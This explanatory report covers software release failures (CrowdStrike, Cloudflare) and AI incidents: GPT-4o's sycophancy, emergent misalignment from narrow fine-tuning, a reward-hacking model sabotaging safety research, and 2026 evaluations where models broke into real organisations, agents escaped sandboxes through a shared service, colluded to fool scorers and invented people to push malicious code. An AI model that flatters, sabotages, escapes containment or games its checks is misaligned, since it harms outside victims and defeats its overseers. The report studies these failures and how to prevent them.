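Trying the new rules on a few computers first would have exposed the fault, because those computers would have crashed almost immediately. Treating the rules as code would not necessarily have caught it, since the mismatch was in the sensor, which had passed all the tests for code and its own staged release. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them. It also tests every value without a wildcard, and the sensor now checks that a value exists before reading it.

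### Cloudflare: three hours in 2025, and a safety project in 2026

On 18 November 2025, a data file also disrupted much of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites. Its bot-detection software used a list of web traffic traits, which Cloudflare rebuilt every five minutes and sent to all its machines. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its post-mortem that a change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates. This pushed the list past the traffic-routing software's limit of 200 entries, and that software failed. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so good and bad lists alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed, which led staff to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped the new lists and restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 2.30 pm UTC, about three hours after the first errors.

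Cloudflare's release process had the same gap as CrowdStrike's. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company released software in stages but sent configuration to its whole network within seconds. The company began a programme to release configuration in stages too.

On 20 February 2026 a change made under that programme caused another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to automate a risky manual job, removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new software was supposed to request the blocks awaiting deletion. Because it left a value blank, it received a list of all 4,306 blocks and began to delete them. It had withdrawn about 1,100 in 50 minutes when an engineer stopped it. Removing the rest at that pace would have taken nearly two and a half hours more, so the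 gradual deletion limited the damage, although nobody had planned it as a safeguard.

Restoring the addresses took much longer than stopping the program. Customers could reactivate many of the blocks themselves, but about 300 had also lost their settings, and Cloudflare's engineers had to restore those by hand. They finished at 11.03 pm UTC, just over five hours after the first deletions. (Tuber and Trumic give the total as 6 hours and 7 minutes, which does not match their own timeline.)

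Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that the programme was complete. According to *Code Orange* (2026), most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, and software that cannot read a new file keeps using the old one. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented the November outage. That is plausible, because the oversized list caused errors soon after it arrived.

### Staged release, automatic halt, rollback and feature switches

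Staged release means applying a change to a small part of the system or its users first, and extending it to more only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare first runs new software on its employees' traffic, then releases it to growing percentages of its customers, starting with those who use the free service. Before the release, the responsible team has to define which measurements indicate success or failure, how the release will proceed and what to do if it fails.

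An automatic halt stops a release, or the system itself, when a measurement crosses a limit. The monitoring has to treat missing reports as a possible failure, because a crashed computer may be unable to send any. After the February outage, Cloudflare planned a halt that would trigger if too many addresses disappeared, or if they disappeared too quickly, whatever the cause. Knight needed a similar halt for its orders. A strict limit also stops some harmless releases, but this is usually acceptable when a bad one could spread within seconds.

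Rollback works only if the old version is still available and can handle the data it will receive. Knight's old software could not handle the data it received. A company can check beforehand whether rollback will work by installing a new version on a test system, feeding it realistic data and then rolling it back.

A feature switch lets staff turn part of a program on or off without installing anything. A company can install new code switched off, then turn it on for a few users at a time. If the code causes problems, switching it off is faster than reinstalling the old version.

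Switches can also cause accidents. Knight's flag was effectively a feature switch that started different functions on different servers. Giving each feature its own switch and deleting old code that nobody needs avoids that problem. Staff also have to test that the switch works. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's staff used an emergency switch to turn off an internal testing tool. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered an old bug. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the fault lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of its web traffic.

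### A worked example

Suppose a company sends a faulty update to 10 million computers, and it crashes every computer that receives it. Repairing each one by hand takes 15 minutes.

| Release | Computers crashed | Repair work |
|---|---|---|
| To all at once | 10,000,000 | 2,500,000 hours |
| To 1% first, then halted | 100,000 | 25,000 hours |
| To 0.01% first, then halted | 1,000 | 250 hours |

Starting with 1% of computers reduces the damage by a factor of 100, but 100,000 crashed computers would still be a serious incident. A company with this many customers should start with its own machines and a group much smaller than 1%.

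The saving also depends on halting the release in time. Suppose that the update goes to 1% of the computers at once, to 10% after ten minutes and to all of them after 20. If the company needs 15 minutes to notice the crashes and halt the release, a million computers have already crashed. If it needs 25 minutes, they all have. At every stage, the company therefore needs

waiting time > time for the fault to appear + time to notice it and halt

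CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its update. Releasing it in half-hour stages would not have contained the fault if people had taken as long to react, but an automatic halt could have.

### Faults that pass a small trial

A trial is most likely to catch faults that appear quickly and on most machines. In the next table, the same invented company runs a trial on 1% of its computers for one day.

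| Fault | Crashes in the trial | Crashes after full release |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes one computer in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Crashes every computer after three days | 0 | 10,000,000 |
| Crashes every computer when a certain setting changes | 0 | 10,000,000, if the setting changes everywhere |

A rare fault is hard to detect in a trial. If about 100 of the 100,000 computers in the trial crash on an ordinary day, that number will often vary by ten through chance, so a fault that crashes ten more would not stand out. But a rare fault does limited damage unless the few computers it affects are especially important, such as those in hospitals. A delayed fault is more dangerous because it can reach every computer before it harms any of them. Waiting longer at each stage helps, but no company can wait long enough to catch every slow fault.

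Google had a fault of the last type in June 2025. According to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025), faulty code passed a region-by-region release because nothing triggered it. On 12 June somebody added a policy record with blank fields, which Google's systems copied around the world within seconds, triggering the fault in every region. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google believed a feature switch would have let it catch the fault in staging. The switch would have helped only if somebody had turned the feature on there and tested it with a record like the faulty one. Staging can't replace tests with unusual data, such as blank fields or a 21st value that isn't a wildcard.

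### Changes that cannot be reversed, and urgent fixes

Rolling back software does not undo what it has already done. Knight still owned the unwanted shares after SMARS stopped, and CrowdStrike's customers still had computers that would not start. Software that deletes data, sends money or alters many machines therefore needs safeguards in place before it runs. A program can save a copy before deleting anything, process a small batch and wait before continuing, or hide a record for a week before erasing it.

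Security updates create pressure to skip the trial, because customers remain exposed while it runs. The December 2025 outage at Cloudflare happened while staff were protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. They released the protective change in stages. A separate change caused the outage by turning off a testing tool that had no effect on customers' traffic. Staff sent that change through a system that delivered it to every server within seconds.

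Whether to skip a trial depends on how many computers attackers are breaking into in the meantime. Suppose attackers break into 50 of the 10 million computers an hour, and one urgent update in 1,000 crashes every computer that receives it. Sending an update to everyone at once then causes 10,000 crashes on average, compared with 100 if the company first tries it on 1% of computers for an hour. The trial prevents 9,900 crashes but allows 50 break-ins, so skipping it makes sense only if a break-in does at least about 200 times as much harm as a crash. If attackers break into 5,000 computers an hour, a break-in needs to be only about twice as harmful as a crash. Even then, the company could shorten the trial to ten minutes, which is long enough for a fault like CrowdStrike's to appear.

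## AI model updates that changed more than intended

CrowdStrike's faulty rules crashed computers almost at once, so a short trial would have exposed them. An update to an AI model can instead make some of its answers worse while every server keeps running normally. Changing any of four parts of the product can alter its answers. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Companies set them by training, which *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides into pre-training on huge amounts of text and post-training, which adapts the model to people's preferences and particular tasks. The system instructions, or system prompt, are text that the company places before every conversation, such as "keep answers short". Tools let the model search the web, open files or run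 programs. The serving software sends each request to a server and turns the model's calculations into words.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main model, GPT-4o, with an updated version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* describes an experiment in which it applauded acute psychotic episodes. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes another, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the update gives a figure for how often such answers occurred.

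The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came about. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes it had developed separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

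Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose that the original signals score a frank answer 30 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes gives the flattering answer 12 extra points. Testing each change separately would not reveal a problem, because the frank answer would still be 18 points ahead. With all three changes, the frank answer is 6 points behind, and training starts to favour flattery.

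OpenAI did also test the combined model:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No measure of flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
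| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The user trial resembled a staged release, but it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users approved of, then checked whether users approved of it. A flattering model does well on both counts, so the trial provided little independent check on whether training had made the model flattering.

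The expert testers were the only check that picked up a problem, and OpenAI overruled them because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, because none of the testers had explicitly reported flattery and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI does not say how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so we cannot judge how reliable their unease was as a warning. Still, OpenAI could easily have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers to identify what bothered them.

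By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Rollback works well for model weights because they are stored as a file, and an old copy does not degrade.

OpenAI promised that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could now block a release even if the measurements looked good. Previously it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It also promised to add a test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had expected this update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance. The same weakness in managing change is familiar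 in industrial plants, where staff treat a slightly different part as a replacement in kind.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less lazy but also less honest about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI publicly confirmed that it cancelled the release because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI thus blocked a release over the kind of behaviour that its 2025 process only tracked, though one cancelled release does not prove that the new process is reliable.

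### Faults in the software around the model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering the quality to save money. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) denies this and attributes the decline to three faults in the serving software.

The first fault misrouted some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers greatly increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected more than average, because a conversation that started on the wrong server was likely to stay there.

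The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on one type of server. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. Willison counts 56.5 hours of degraded answers from the model Opus 4.1. Another model, Sonnet 4, was affected until 2 September.

The third error came from a repair. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then picking at random among the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely candidate was sometimes missing from the list, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A repair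 that looked sound had therefore removed a barrier against a latent error, which nobody had known the workaround provided. The error was hard to reproduce because it came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with the exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic tests its models before release and tries changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed all three faults. One reason was that the model often recovered from an isolated mistake and still gave a good answer. Another is that a fault affecting few requests barely changes an overall score. Suppose that a test of 1,000 questions normally gives 80% correct answers, and that a fault lowers this to 40% for 0.8% of requests. The overall score would fall by 0.32 percentage points, which nobody would notice because chance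 alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. The test would need about 62,500 questions for the drop to reach even twice the normal variation. Targeted checks cost far less, and Anthropic added one for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, the only place where a routing fault appears.

Similar trouble returned in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights:

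| Change | In force | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the answers less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug deleted it again at every later step, which made the model forgetful and repetitive |
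| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | Coding quality fell |

The first change did what Anthropic intended, but was a poor trade-off. The second contained an ordinary programming error that passed human and automated reviews and several layers of tests. The error appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce.

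The third change was an instruction to be brief. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the system instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. An instruction about style had made the model worse at programming, which the original tests had not detected. Anthropic now promises to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system instructions, and to add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

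### Old instructions for Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This failure also came from outside the model's weights. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update the night before had accidentally restored a set of discarded instructions. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI had stopped using them without deleting them, as Knight Capital had done with its Power Peg code.

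xAI's engineers tested the old instructions line by line and blamed three of them. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply in an engaging way, like a human. The second would be harmless under a post about football. Under a hateful post, it steered Grok towards more hatred. Whoever wrote that line had probably pictured ordinary posts, so this is a case of an unstated assumption about how people would use the product.

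The accident may not have been the whole cause. Days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The deliberate and accidental changes pushed Grok in a similar direction, and outsiders must rely on xAI's account of how much each contributed.

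xAI had already had two warnings that year. In February an employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and did so without asking anyone for confirmation, a company cofounder told users, as Fortune (2025) reports. In May, Grok spent several hours bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and promised better safeguards, including publication of the text, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Publication is useful, since users had spotted the February line by reading it. But it does not help if other software adds further instructions while the chatbot is running. The published text then resembles an accurate drawing of a pipe to which somebody has since added a branch.

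### Why training spreads beyond its target

Removing something a model has learnt is harder than deleting a bad instruction, because a model has no separate component for each behaviour. A crew on an oil platform can close two valves and work on one pump while the other runs, but nobody can isolate one behaviour of a language model while repairing another. The same weights help to produce answers about cooking, medicine and computer code, so training that improves one kind of answer also changes weights that the others depend on.

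OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a harmless unintended change in its models, which kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These users received 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers, but those answers contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest.

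The source of the models' creature words was a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI then used some of the models' answers to train later models, which reinforced the habit.

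OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that had encouraged creature words, and filtered those words out of its training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so it had to add an instruction telling the model to avoid them. The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights. The mentions of goblins were harmless, and people noticed them because the word is unusual. A reward that slightly encouraged overconfident medical advice would have been harder to detect, because there would have been no rare word to search for.

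### Fine-tuning and the loss of safety training

Many organisations fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as customer letters or legal documents. The original developer has usually trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and its customers expect it to keep refusing them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that this safety training may not survive fine-tuning.

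"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (2023) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 were fine-tuned on widely used collections of ordinary questions and answers, then given harmful requests. With one such collection, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from about 5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to 16% for Llama 2. Nobody had tried to weaken the models' safety training. Both models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current products, but a company that fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose, such as writing better letters, still needs to test again whether it refuses harmful requests.

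### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can cause broader and stranger damage than the loss of some refusals. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a user asking for help with a program and the assistant supplying code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained no opinions and no advice about anything else. When the researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers contained dangerous advice, admiration for tyrants or claims that AI should enslave humans.

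The modified GPT-4o gave answers that were misaligned in this sense about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming, gave such answers about 5% of the time on the eight selected questions. Another AI model graded the answers, so the percentages depend partly on its judgement.

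A control model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such effect, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Another control was trained on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a computer security class, and it did not show the effect either. Only the apparent intention differed, which suggests that the original insecure-code model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. A third model, trained to accept harmful requests, accepted more of them than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions, so the effect is not just a greater willingness to accept such requests.

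In one variation, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to the open questions only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Other groups soon found the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and some models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In an extended version of their work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported rates of around 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model. The basic finding is therefore solid, though the rate varies widely with the model,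 the data and the questions.

The best explanation so far comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of activity patterns inside the affected models. Training on bad examples strengthened a pattern that was associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text. Artificially strengthening this pattern made a healthy model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. This fits the result of the control with the security class. Training seems to have adjusted a general tendency to write like a certain sort of character, because that was an easy way to produce the narrow behaviour in the examples. In the same study, further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour, so at least in these experiments the damage was easy to repair once somebody had found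 it.

All these researchers chose bad examples on purpose, so their work doesn't show whether the same thing would happen in normal training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to an answer. They trained a model on real programming exercises in which it could cheat, for instance by making a test pass without solving the problem. The set-up was still partly artificial, because they had first given the model information about such tricks. Once the model had learnt to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways. When asked to work on software for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

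Ordinary safety training then fixed the model's behaviour in conversations but not in tasks where it acted on its own, such as programming, so someone who tested it only by chatting would have missed the remaining problem. Stating in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in these exercises worked better. The model still cheated, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the security class, the training apparently affected the model's general character less when the behaviour was permitted. It would still be better to repair the exercises so that cheating earns no reward, but nobody can be sure of finding every loophole.

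### How much damage ordinary fine-tuning does

The results above do not mean that fine-tuning always damages a model. Training on secure code did no detectable harm in the experiment by Betley and colleagues, and even their damaged GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models in the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues gave no harmful answer to at least two thirds of the harmful requests, and gentler training settings did less damage than aggressive ones. Studies of this kind tend to attract attention when they find something alarming. The published rates can't be read as the risk of a typical fine-tuning job, because nobody has counted how many of the models that companies have fine-tuned over the years became noticeably less safe.

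Developers can also reduce the damage. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed a few hundred examples of safe refusals into the training data, about 3% of the total. This made their models substantially safer without much loss of ability. With too many such examples, however, the models began to refuse harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones. Qi and colleagues found that a similar mixture helped but did not fully restore the models' original safety.

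No list of test questions can cover everything that people might ask a modified model, so it would be useful to inspect the model directly, as an inspector looks for a crack in a pylon. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can show whether anyone has altered the model's weights, but not whether the change did any harm. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tests a tool that measures how clearly a model's internal activity separates harmful requests from similar harmless ones. The tool takes less than a minute and does not require the model to answer any questions.

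The tool classified 10 of 14 small open models correctly. It flagged one whose label did not indicate a problem but which complied with 95% of harmful test requests. It also passed a model that complied with 97%, because fine-tuning had changed that model's answers while leaving the internal pattern intact. Most of the altered models had had their safety training deliberately removed or had never had any, so the results provide little evidence of how well the tool detects accidental damage, which is likely to be subtler. For now, a developer who has fine-tuned a model has to compare the old and new versions' answers to questions on a wide range of subjects, including those the training was not meant to affect, and keep the old weights in case the answers have got worse.

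## AI incidents during testing and training in 2026

Training modifies a model, and an evaluation tests the result. Either may be done with reduced safeguards. To measure how well a model can attack computers, a laboratory switches off the filters that would block the attempt, much as a shipyard shuts down fire pumps to repair them. It then relies on a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model from reaching anything real. In 2026, models being tested by Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, acted against real organisations and people.

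### An internet connection that nobody had checked

Anthropic gets outside companies to build some of its security tests and help run them. In a typical test, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but the tests involving one contractor, Irregular, did have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about the connection, and Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped.

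Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations, three in all. In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one.

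Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the program on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. One incident per model is too little evidence to show that newer models behave better, and Anthropic itself warns against concluding much from it.

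The first break-in happened in April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three incidents until 23 and 24 July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. It has promised to monitor test records continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. It also halted training for a time, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

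### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that work through a task on their own using tools. Their sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet and were supposed to keep the agents apart from one another. But all the agents could download software from one shared service inside OpenAI's network. They used this service to exchange messages, and they escaped their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws in it. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

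OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a series of warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others on the shared service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
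| 4–6 July | The service fails; staff find that somebody has taken control of it, and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Security tests resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents |

OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in a week after it ended, and nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the service. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

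Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts, impossible tasks played a large role. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

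METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period METR could examine and could remove any non-public information. METR's review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI, though it is fairly credible because it is unflattering to the company.

The research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could still use the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded probing the surrounding systems, and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on. Staff blocked the known routes in early July, but this repair to the service did not remove what the model had learnt, which was in effect a latent error in its weights.

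By 25 July OpenAI had blocked the test, removed the shared service from that environment and stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It has since begun putting two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work.

### An open connection by choice

AISI's sandbox kept the agents separate from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, took too long to reconsider as models improved.

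AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

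These actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a general security alarm that was not designed to monitor the test detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access, and is adding checks that each task is solvable, as well as live monitoring.

AISI recorded attempted break-ins in one run in 12, in a test where every agent had internet access. Anthropic recorded successful break-ins in about one run in 23,500, across a wide range of tests, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

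### Pauses and the conditions for restarting

OpenAI paused some of its work four times in 2026. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July, describes the first pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the next two. The fourth followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

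| Pause | What stopped | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | New tests, more alignment training, monitoring of whole tasks |
| After the Hugging Face incident | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet through tools | A decision on each piece of work separately |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger research environments, simulated attacks on them, wider monitoring |
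| 11 days from 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Simulated attacks, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown |

In August OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had produced evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Under a new rule, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alarm concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. The requirement to pause matters more than faster detection, because an alarm did reach staff on 27 June and they let the test continue. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to reduce it.

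On 28 September, during the last pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter condition, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, to training itself. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

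Training resumed three days later, on 1 October. OpenAI had first set teams of agents to attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for an agent to escape without its monitors detecting it. This is useful evidence for a safety case, but a safety case also needs an argument. METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in a separate review. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

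At the start of December 2026, OpenAI's policy was to train its frontier models without live internet access and to use a safety-case process that required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its models and records, and one of them, METR, will examine its largest reinforcement learning run. The four have yet to report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same access as employees. California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

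### A pump does not look for another way out

Isolating industrial equipment includes proving that the isolation works, and nobody had that proof for the flange on Piper Alpha. The equivalent check for a sandbox is to try to reach an outside address from inside it before the test begins. This takes a minute and would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. The contract also needs to name the person who runs the check, since a laboratory and its contractor can each assume that the other has done it.

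The same check would have falsely reassured OpenAI. Its sandboxes did block direct connections, but the agents could still get out through a service they were allowed to use. The check would not have applied at AISI, where the connection was meant to be open.

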